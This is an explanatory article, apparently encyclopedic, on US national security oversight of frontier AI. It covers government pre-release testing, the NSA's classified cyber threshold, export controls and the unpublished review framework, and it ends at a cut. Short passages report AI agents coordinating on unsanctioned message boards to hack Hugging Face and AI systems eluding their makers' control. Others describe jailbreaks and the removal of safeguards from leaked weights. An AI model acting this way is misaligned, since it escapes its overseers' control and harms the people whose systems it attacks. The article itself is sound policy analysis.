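# National security safeguards in US AI regulation: government testing, model access and export controls

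## The risks, the agencies and their legal powers

Through national security safeguards in AI regulation, the US federal government tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from strengthening the country's adversaries or enabling serious attacks. Officials test powerful models before their developers release them, influence which organizations use them first, and control exports of models and of the chips that train and run them. As of early December 2026, this system rests on presidential orders, voluntary agreements with companies, and export law that Congress wrote with other technologies in mind. No single statute establishes it. The main dispute is whether export law now in effect requires companies to get a license before releasing a model inside the United States.

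*Frontier models* are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their day. A model can drop out of this category when better ones appear. Since June 2026, federal policy has also used a narrower term, *covered frontier model*, for a model that the Director of the National Security Agency determines has cyber capabilities above a classified threshold.

### The risks

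AI-assisted hacking has driven most of the recent policy. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. Anthropic's own *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) called it "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". An attacker must find a flaw in a piece of software and then write an exploit that takes advantage of it, as Epoch AI explains in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Anthropic tested the second step with its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, which worked from flaws it had found in the Firefox browser and produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced them 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment, according to the passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos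 to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

Those numbers come from the company that sells the model, but outsiders broadly agreed. Epoch AI, a research group, gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development. The British government's AI Security Institute reported a step up over earlier models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It also found that the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks, as Help Net Security describes in *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. The more immediate danger that spring was probably a skilled attacker working much faster, or an attack on a poorly defended hospital.

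An older worry is that AI models could help people make or use weapons. President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) covered models that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The focus on non-experts matters because state weapons programs already have their own experts. Evaluators therefore try to measure *uplift*, which is how much further a person gets with the model than without it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, is accepting comments on draft guidance for evaluating uplift until February 22, 2027.

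Rival militaries can gain from AI without misusing it in the ordinary sense, because a model that plans logistics or writes software well is useful to any army. President Donald Trump's June 2026 memorandum to the security agencies, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), says that competitors are fielding AI and autonomous technologies for military and intelligence purposes with little regard for human oversight. It orders the intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI. Blocking questions about nerve agents does not reduce this risk, so policy on rivals also covers chips and general-purpose ability.

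Biden's order also covered loss of control, meaning models able to evade human control or oversight through deception or concealment. Current policy addresses this risk the least. The classified threshold of June 2026 measures only cyber capabilities, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. In September 2026, however, after alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

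### Weights and hosted access

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights, the model's architecture (the design that determines how those numbers combine) and enough computing power can run the model. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell *remote access*. The customer sends a prompt over the internet, the company's computers run the model, and the customer receives only the answer.

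A company that hosts its model can watch for dangerous requests, refuse them, close accounts, tighten safeguards, or withdraw the model. None of these measures work on someone who has a copy of the weights. That person can train the safeguards away, and nobody can recall the file. This is true whether they stole the weights or downloaded an *open-weight model*, one whose developer published the weights for anyone to use. Executive Order 14110 seems to take this into account, because its definition covered models based on what they could do, even if they reached users with safeguards attached.

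Hosting a model carries its own risks. A user may find a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. A competitor may collect the model's answers in bulk and train another model on them, a practice called *distillation*, which transfers some of the ability without transferring the weights. Export controls are also harder to apply to hosted access, because they were developed for goods and technical data that cross a border. A file of weights fits that description far better than an answer from a remote server does.

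### Who does what

Of the agencies described here, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, has the firmest power to compel an AI developer. It controls exports of items with both civilian and military uses through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the authority of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). BIS can require a license before a company ships a listed item abroad. It can also treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a *deemed export*). In some cases, BIS can impose a license requirement without first writing a public rule, by sending a company an *"is informed" letter* that names the transactions covered.

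The main job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is testing models, but it has almost no compulsory powers. By October 2026 it had been renamed to include "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. According to NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses foreign models, including GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

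CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, the Associated Press found. A new director held the post for only days in April 2026, a successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The center has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular systems, and in August Congress began asking why. Some work is still published through partners. In October the company Scale released DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks, under an arrangement with the center (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

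Control over the center is moving toward the White House. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relays a report by The Information that three of the center's senior officials would move there and answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the center might now soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others expect the move to bring it prominence and perhaps money, and both could prove right. The center cannot compel anyone, so it depends on influencing officials who can. Without published results, however, outsiders can't easily tell whether its advice has changed.

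The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, handles the classified work. Its director decides which models count as covered frontier models. Under NSPM-11, its AI Security Center is also to partner with willing companies to protect their models from theft and distillation. These partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, running joint exercises that probe a system for weaknesses, and helping to vet staff.

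The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps critical infrastructure operators. Its binding directives apply to federal agencies, not AI companies. Under the new policy, it mainly gets defensive tools, including powerful models where appropriate, to organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Treasury Department is responsible for forming a clearinghouse through which government, AI companies and infrastructure operators find software flaws and distribute the fixes.

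CISA and the Treasury may not be equipped for this work. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (Brennan Center, 2026) reports that the administration had shrunk CISA's workforce by a third and pushed out almost every senior career official. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, thinks the Treasury knows the threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead a response across the whole government. Funding may matter as much. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

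Congress writes the laws, and it funds and questions the agencies. Only Congress could create and fund an independent body to test or license models. So far it has left oversight of AI developers mostly to the executive branch. In October, Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new coordinating "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

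### Four powers that are easy to confuse

These bodies draw on powers of very different strength, and a good deal of the public argument runs them together.

| Power | Who exercises it | Legal footing | Can a developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for information | Commerce Department | Defense Production Act, under Executive Order 14110, until January 2025; mainly voluntary agreements since | Not under the 2023 order; generally yes now |
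| Testing a model | CAISI and NSA | Agreements with developers and a voluntary framework | Yes |
| Restricting exports | BIS | ECRA and the EAR | No |
| Blocking release | No agency has an express power | Congress has passed no such statute | Does not arise |

Officials can read a company's report of what it measured or test the model themselves. Neither reporting nor testing stops a release. If government testers are concerned by what they find and the developer disagrees, the developer can in principle release the model anyway. In practice, the Brennan Center observes, developers know that releasing a model without the government's approval could bring legal and financial trouble, so they face pressure to cooperate even though cooperation is legally voluntary.

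An export restriction limits who may receive a technology but in principle leaves Americans free to use it. This works for chips, but if the operator of an online service cannot reliably tell which customers are foreign nationals, the only sure way to block them may be to block everyone. Trump's June 2026 order on AI security, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. But another clause preserves agencies' existing legal authority, which includes BIS's export powers.

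### From reporting to pre-release review

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It used the Defense Production Act to make developers report to the government. That 1950 law gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. A company that was building a potential "dual-use foundation model", or showed that it intended to, had to disclose its current and planned training. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how it protected them, and how the model performed when testers tried to make it misbehave.

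Until the Commerce Department set technical criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The order also told the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious hacking. Developers had to inform the government but did not need its permission.

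Testing began alongside the reporting. The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute after the order (NIST, 2024), and agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute access to the companies' major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the results or include every frontier company.

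Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. The Defense Production Act remained in force. The government's testing body continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with less talk of safety. The administration also dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation from the last days of the Biden administration that would have extended export controls to some model weights.

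Trump's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 put innovation ahead of guardrails but still called for CAISI to evaluate models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, according to Just Security's *Assessing the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*. The plan also endorsed denying adversaries advanced computing power and enforcing export controls more strictly. A week earlier, though, the administration had approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a powerful chip for running AI models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the sales would keep rivals "addicted to the American technology stack". The plan gave little guidance on how to weigh that goal against denying adversaries computing power.

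In April 2026, Anthropic declined to make its model Mythos Preview generally available. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to roughly 50 organizations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, so that they could repair their software before attackers had comparable tools. By June 2, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) that it was adding about 150 organizations. No law required the restriction, and Anthropic decided on its own which hospitals, banks and software makers would get early access, a choice that affected the public.

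The government was moving back toward early testing by then. In May, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (ExecutiveGov, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government access to covered frontier models before other *trusted partners*, the organizations that receive a restricted model ahead of the public. The lawyers Austin and Barsky (2026) called the order a notable shift for an administration that had championed a nearly hands-off approach. The Congressional Research Service stressed continuity, since the order still relied on voluntary cooperation and existing authorities. The two readings are compatible because companies could still refuse, but *pre-release review* was White House policy again, now with the NSA and the Treasury in leading roles.

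The voluntary framework was due by August 1. On June 12, when the classified tests were not yet in place, BIS used its export powers to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models, one of which was already available to the public.

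## Deciding which models need review

The Commerce Department published no criteria for choosing the next model after its June 2026 order to Anthropic. Government testers can study only a few models closely, so a review system needs a way to choose them. Officials could go by the computing power used in training, by what the model can do in tests, or by the size of the company. They could also decide case by case, as the department did.

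| Basis for selection | What it catches | What it misses | How a developer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very large training runs, before they finish | Smaller models with dangerous abilities | Distill a stronger model or build on an existing one |
| Measured capability | Any model that passes the threshold, however its developer made it | Abilities that testers don't look for or fail to bring out | Decline the test, or improve the model afterwards |
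| Developer's size | Everything a large company builds | Small companies with powerful models | Move the work to a separate company |
| Case-by-case decision | Whatever worries officials, including surprises | Models that officials don't know about | Stay out of sight, or win officials over |

### Counting training compute

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform to train a model. The standard estimate for a language model is:

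training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are roughly the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. Each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the model. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimate counts only these *active* parameters.

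Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations, which is below the reporting threshold of 10^26 in Biden's 2023 order. Training it on 50 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26, so the developer would have had to report it. The model crosses the threshold at about 42 trillion tokens, but its abilities don't change in any particular way at that point. Both versions are well above the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

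Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, follows this method under EU guidelines. Its count includes 32 chips that only graded the model's answers during each stage of reinforcement learning. Applying the formula above to the original training data would have missed them. Near a threshold, including or excluding such chips could determine whether a law applies.

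Compute is an attractive criterion because a developer knows the figure in advance and can hardly hide the equipment. If a chip peaks at 2 × 10^15 operations a second and reaches 40 percent of that in practice, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 16,000 chips for 90 days. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends compute thresholds on the grounds that they place little burden on the industry, since only a few companies can manage such runs, and only once or twice a year.

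A government that wants to review only a small number of models has to keep raising its compute threshold. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, two years after a government set a threshold at the frontier, new frontier models would use 25 times that much compute. But each time officials raise the threshold, they stop reviewing models as large as the ones that worried them before. This is acceptable only if those models have turned out to be harmless or defenders have caught up.

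*The Closing Window* (2026) sets out two conditions for a training threshold to work. Advanced models must require large clusters of chips that the government monitors, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. A developer could undermine the monitoring by spreading one training run over many small clusters. The second condition is the harder problem, because there are now several ways to get a capable model from a modest training run.

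A compute threshold can miss abilities that a model gains through distillation, which is training on a stronger model's output. A developer might train a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, some of them written by a much stronger model. By the formula, this takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 2 percent of the 10^26 threshold. The count leaves out the compute that another developer used to train the stronger model, although the small model owes some of its abilities to that training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes this as decoupling a model's abilities from the original training run.

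Later training causes a similar problem. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a trained model practice tasks and rewards it for success, which can make it much better at a skill such as finding software flaws. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, typically takes less than 1 percent of the original run's compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Adding 1 percent to the 7.2 × 10^25 operations in the example leaves the model far below the threshold, regardless of the skills it has gained.

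The count excludes compute used to run a model, though a model can get better results by reasoning for longer, or by trying a problem a hundred times and keeping the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold regimes and finds that none attaches obligations to this compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a score that is a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and compute used to run the model. This score would be a better guide to ability, but a developer can't know before release how much compute its customers will use.

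The same budget buys more AI capability every month. In an Epoch AI study, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The price falls about 75-fold a year when a level of ability is new, and less than fivefold a year two years later.

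These are prices for running models, so they don't show how much compute was used to train them. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, and the price of using models for hacking may change at a different rate. Still, the figures are a reason not to rely on a training threshold. Many people may be able to afford an ability that only a well-funded group could use at scale a year earlier, even if no one has started a larger training run.

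*Beyond Training* still describes compute as a useful pre-screen, and that seems right. A very large training run is a good reason for officials to contact the developer early, though a small one is weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Capability, company size and individual decisions

A capability test measures the abilities officials worry about, and it works the same way on a distilled model as on a large one. Biden's order combined this approach with a compute threshold. The order's definition, as printed in the Federal Register, also required at least tens of billions of parameters and extended to models that someone could easily modify to gain dangerous abilities. Any test of a finished model has to account for such changes, since a developer or customer may improve the model soon afterward.

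Tests also reveal dangerous capabilities only after the developer has paid to train the model and holds weights worth stealing. A low score may only mean that the testers ran out of time or lacked the right tools.

A single model may be the wrong thing to test. In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* recommended choosing developers for review instead of individual models. The advocacy group argued that the abilities of current systems come from a combination of the model, the computing power behind it and its *scaffolding*, the software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents used unsanctioned message boards that summer to coordinate a large hack of the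 AI platform Hugging Face. A benchmark run on one copy of the model could easily have missed that danger.

Reviewing whole companies would cover such systems, but it would also cover many harmless products, and a start-up with little revenue could still escape review while distilling or fine-tuning its way to a dangerous model. Legislators who go by revenue, as some states do, have to count affiliated companies together, or a large developer could move its riskiest work into a small subsidiary. Size is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford a compliance department, but it is a poor guide to danger and is becoming less reliable as the cost of AI falls.

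Case-by-case decisions let officials respond to developments that no threshold covers. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause that work, but it is unclear whether all of them did. Officials could act because the companies had come to them. A threshold for finished models would have been little use, since the concern was about research still under way.

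VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. Because the government keeps these decisions private, companies can't learn from them what is acceptable, and outsiders can't check whether it treats competitors alike. The lack of a fixed threshold prevents developers from designing models to fall just below one, but it also makes good relations with the deciding officials very valuable.

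### The classified threshold

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, relies on a capability test. Section 3(a) directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order assigns "such a determination" to the NSA Director, who consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. It sets no compute figure and no deadline for deciding whether any particular model is covered.

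The wording is somewhat unclear about whether the Director sets the threshold or determines the status of each model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) adopts the second reading, which is the usual one. Under either reading, the NSA helps determine both, because it also helps write the benchmark.

Designation doesn't oblige a developer to do anything. It leads to a request for early access of up to 30 days, which the developer can refuse. If it does, the NSA presumably has to wait until the model is on sale to test it. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers can't refuse the designation itself, and the government has to share its assessments only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained on X that the NSA decides which models to designate through "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest".

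It is unclear how much testing has taken place. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in August 2026, "We want access to all the models." He didn't disclose whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model, and Defense One could not establish that the program was fully operating. VandeHei's report in December suggests that a good deal of testing was happening out of public view by then.

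### Secrecy and predictability

There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. Publishing realistic hacking tasks could show a foreign intelligence service which weaknesses the NSA considers important and how it finds them. Developers who knew the tasks could train a model to fall just short of the threshold, and if the tasks circulated online, models might learn the answers by accident. A reaction published by the think tank IAPS counted the classified benchmarks among the order's important steps toward managing frontier AI risks more systematically.

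*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) argues that developers should be able to predict whether a model will be covered before its training run finishes, so that they can prepare for the review. A release date, a customer contract or an investment may depend on it. Section 3(b) of the order partly addresses this objection by letting developers ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation, and a company that talks to the NSA every week can probably manage without a published threshold.

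Smaller AI developers may not be able to tell whether their models need review. The administration finished its framework for early access by August 1 and decided to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration previewed the framework with a selected group that largely excluded smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked Trump to publish it, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The administration later refused to produce key documents, despite having reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The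 Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

De Mooy suggests a compromise modeled on export law. For decades, officials have published the encryption key lengths and hardware speeds that make a product subject to export controls, while keeping their own assessment methods classified. For AI, they could publish the compute or capability criteria that determine which models need review and keep the tests secret.

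A public compute threshold would again give developers ways to avoid review by staying under it. To prevent that, the NSA would need to keep the right to review models below the threshold, and developers would lose some of the certainty they had gained. Even so, the government could publish the kinds of ability that lead to designation, the standard of evidence and the procedure for requesting a ruling. These rules would reveal no test questions, so the case for keeping them secret is much weaker than the case for keeping the benchmark secret.

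### What a cyber test leaves out

Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model can score below the NSA's threshold and still help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, deceive the people supervising it, or be useful to a foreign military. CAISI tests for some of these risks under its own agreements with developers, but its findings can't cause a model to be covered by the order.

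For general-purpose models, the gap may be smaller than it looks, because a model that reasons well enough to write exploits is probably also strong in chemistry. A cyber test may therefore flag it without measuring its chemistry skills. Specialized models are more of a problem. The Federation of American Scientists mentions work at Stanford that used AI-assisted biological design to engineer phages, viruses that attack bacteria. The phages have medical uses, but a model built for that kind of design could raise serious biosecurity questions even if it couldn't hack anything.

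Even within cybersecurity, outsiders can't tell which skills the benchmark tests. Finding a flaw in a browser is a different skill from finding a mathematical weakness in encryption, and officials would presumably want to test both after the events VandeHei describes.

The administration has also left open-weight models out of the testing program, although Section 3(a) makes no exception for them. On the day it told developers about the exclusion, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was at a security conference encouraging countries worldwide to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exclusion is hard to defend on security grounds, because testing before release matters more for open weights, which nobody can recall, than for hosted models.

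### Independent assessors

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. The agency might designate a model unnecessarily, which would delay the developer and waste officials' time, or overlook a dangerous model, which would then reach the public without the extra safeguards. Liu also thinks developers have less reason to volunteer when they can't verify that the NSA applies the same test to everyone.

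Liu would bring in *federally funded research and development centers*, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Universities or nonprofits usually run these centers, and several already do classified work on cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so an AI company can't influence the result by becoming a paying client.

The agencies would write the benchmark as they do now. When a developer volunteered a model, the Defense Department would assign it to a center, whose staff would test it in an isolated environment and keep full logs. For each standard, the center would report whether the model exceeds the threshold or that the result is undetermined. The NSA Director would then decide whether the model needs review. The government already approves cloud services in a similar way. Under a program called FedRAMP, outside assessors examine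 the provider and a federal official accepts or rejects the risk.

This would create a written record, and a Director would need a reason to depart from it. But it only partly meets Liu's own objection. The NSA would still help write the benchmark and give the verdict, so a center could discover that someone had run the test badly but would have little say over whether it was the right test. The centers are independent of AI companies but not of the government, because agencies responsible for carrying out the order sponsor all four that Liu names.

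According to the Federation of American Scientists, the memo's starting estimate is $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, with a one-year pilot as the fallback if the full sum isn't available. Even the lower first-year figure is three times CAISI's annual budget. The money would pay for capacity the government lacks, if VandeHei is right that only the NSA now has the staff and skill to test the best models for this kind of danger.

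Liu accepts that another participant would probably make coordination between agencies slower but thinks the gain in credibility is worth it. The delay could matter more than the cost, because developers give early access to models after the NSA designates them. A slow assessment would either push back the whole schedule or tempt a developer to release the model without waiting for the result. A center could start by assessing an unfinished version, since Section 3(b) covers models under development, but it would then have to check whether further training had made the final version more capable.

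## Giving the government early access and choosing the first users

Under Section 3(b) of Executive Order 14409, a developer that decides to cooperate asks the government whether its model is covered, lets officials use the model for up to 30 days, and works with them to choose the trusted partners who get it next. The administration finished the detailed rules in August 2026 and has refused to publish them. Most of what outsiders know about how the process works in practice comes from two earlier releases, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

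### From the first question to the trusted partners

A developer can ask for a ruling while its model is still in development. Asking early helps with planning, but further training may push the model over the classified threshold after officials have answered. At White House meetings on August 4, however, officials encouraged companies to share versions as close as possible to public release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the framework's contents. Testers then examine something close to what customers will get, but the company has less time before launch to fix any serious problem they find.

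If the model passes the threshold, the developer can give the government access to it. Under the text the White House published, the terms must cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property and what officials may do with the model. These terms matter to developers because a government copy of the weights would be one more copy for a foreign spy to steal, and an official who later joins a competitor will have seen an unreleased product.

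The order leaves open whether officials use the model remotely or receive its weights. Axios' sources described high-security storage, limits on which employees can use a model, and detailed logs of who uses it. Storage rules would make little sense unless the government at least sometimes holds a copy. The order also creates no right enforceable in court, so if an official leaked a developer's secrets, the developer would have to rely on a signed agreement or another law.

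The developer and the government then "collaborate" to select trusted partners. The stated purposes are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order sets no eligibility criteria, no limit on the number of partners or the length of their exclusive access, and no rule for resolving disagreements over whom to select.

### What the 30 days count down to

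Under the order's voluntary system, the government can get access to a model up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe this period as ending at public release. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026), for example, says the government gets access up to 30 days before developers release their models "more broadly". The think tank IAPS correctly describes the period as ending at the release to trusted partners.

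Suppose a developer gives the government access to its model on March 1, officials use all 30 days, and trusted partners get the model 13 days before the public, as they did with GPT-5.6.

| | Under the order | If the 30 days ended at public release |
|---|---|---|
| Government access begins | March 1 | March 1 |
| Trusted partners get the model | March 31 | March 18 |
| Public release | April 13 | March 31 |
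| Government's time before the partners | 30 days | 17 days |
| Total time before public release | 43 days | 30 days |

A company that planned its launch from the news reports would be off by almost two weeks. The gap grows with the length of the partner stage, which a developer can extend indefinitely. If a developer skips that stage, the two timelines are presumably the same. Officials can also finish before the 30-day maximum.

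Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the framework, describes the period as "exclusive" government access before any other entity gets the model. The order doesn't use that word. The difference could matter to outside safety testers and allied governments, which sometimes examine models before release and would have to wait if the government's access were exclusive.

### The 90-day draft and the licensing disclaimer

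An earlier draft would have asked companies for up to 90 days, the Washington Examiner reported. Trump postponed a signing ceremony with technology executives in May, saying he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order, and signed the final version in private nearly two weeks later. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council reportedly had a lot of influence on the new text. Officials had been fighting for weeks over how restrictive and how mandatory the testing should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

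The cut from 90 days to 30 may be smaller than it looks. The Examiner describes the draft's 90 days as ending with a "wider release". If that is accurate, they included any time that trusted partners had the model, which the final order's 30 days do not. A developer whose partners had a model for 60 days would then release it to the public on the same date under either version. But the Examiner describes the final order's period in much the same way, so its description of the draft may be equally imprecise.

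Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, so an agency that wants to compel a developer has to find its authority elsewhere. On the day of the signing, the White House wrote on social media, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", and said such oversight would chill free speech and innovation. PBS reported that Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the order is vague about how models are chosen.

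### The unpublished framework

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework in late July and submitted edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). On August 3, a White House official said the framework was complete but declined to describe its contents. The official told Axios that even if things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

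The three companies had commented on a draft, but neither they nor Meta had seen details of the finished framework before the meetings on August 4, according to Semafor. Axios reported that Nvidia staff also took part that day. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) says officials told the companies about plans to promote the framework at a public event without publishing it. People in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about.

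Few details of the framework have leaked. Axios' sources said that it defines a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. This sounds broader than the order, which bases coverage on cyber capabilities alone. Officials from several agencies take part in a review. Many companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside the program.

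Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote to the administration on the day it announced that the framework was finished. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) contains nine questions and gives the administration 30 days to answer. The senators asked what standards and legal authority officials use to restrict a model, who decides, and how a company can submit evidence or appeal. They also asked how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability too dangerous to release. Finally, they asked about changes to a model that officials request informally while an export restriction is possible, and whether anyone records those requests.

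Reporters asked whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. According to Axios, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond. More than a month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration still had not released the framework. In mid-October, Adam Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has a copy, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

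The nonprofit Protect Democracy had requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, along with participants' names, the terms of participation and the legal authority. It sued on September 1. It said it was not asking for the classified benchmark or threshold. It wanted the documents quickly because developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months, each presumably after another secret review. The left-right coalition that asked Trump to publish the framework that month included the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

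On October 30, the government told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated July 31. A draft executive order from May 24, between the postponed ceremony and the signing, takes up another seven pages. The remaining 46 pages are 28 messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, naming the trusted partners cleared for early access.

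For the framework, the government cited an exemption that protects classified national security information, although the official had implied in August that the document was unclassified. Officials may have classified some or all of it later, or the official may have been imprecise. The government also cited the draft order as its record of the legal authority for the framework. If that is the only such record, there may be no separate legal analysis.

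The messages in the index that name trusted partners run from June 25, the day before OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, to September 17. Officials were therefore clearing partners before the framework existed and for at least six weeks after it was finished. The government said it drew the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government may withhold these records.

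### Two staged releases

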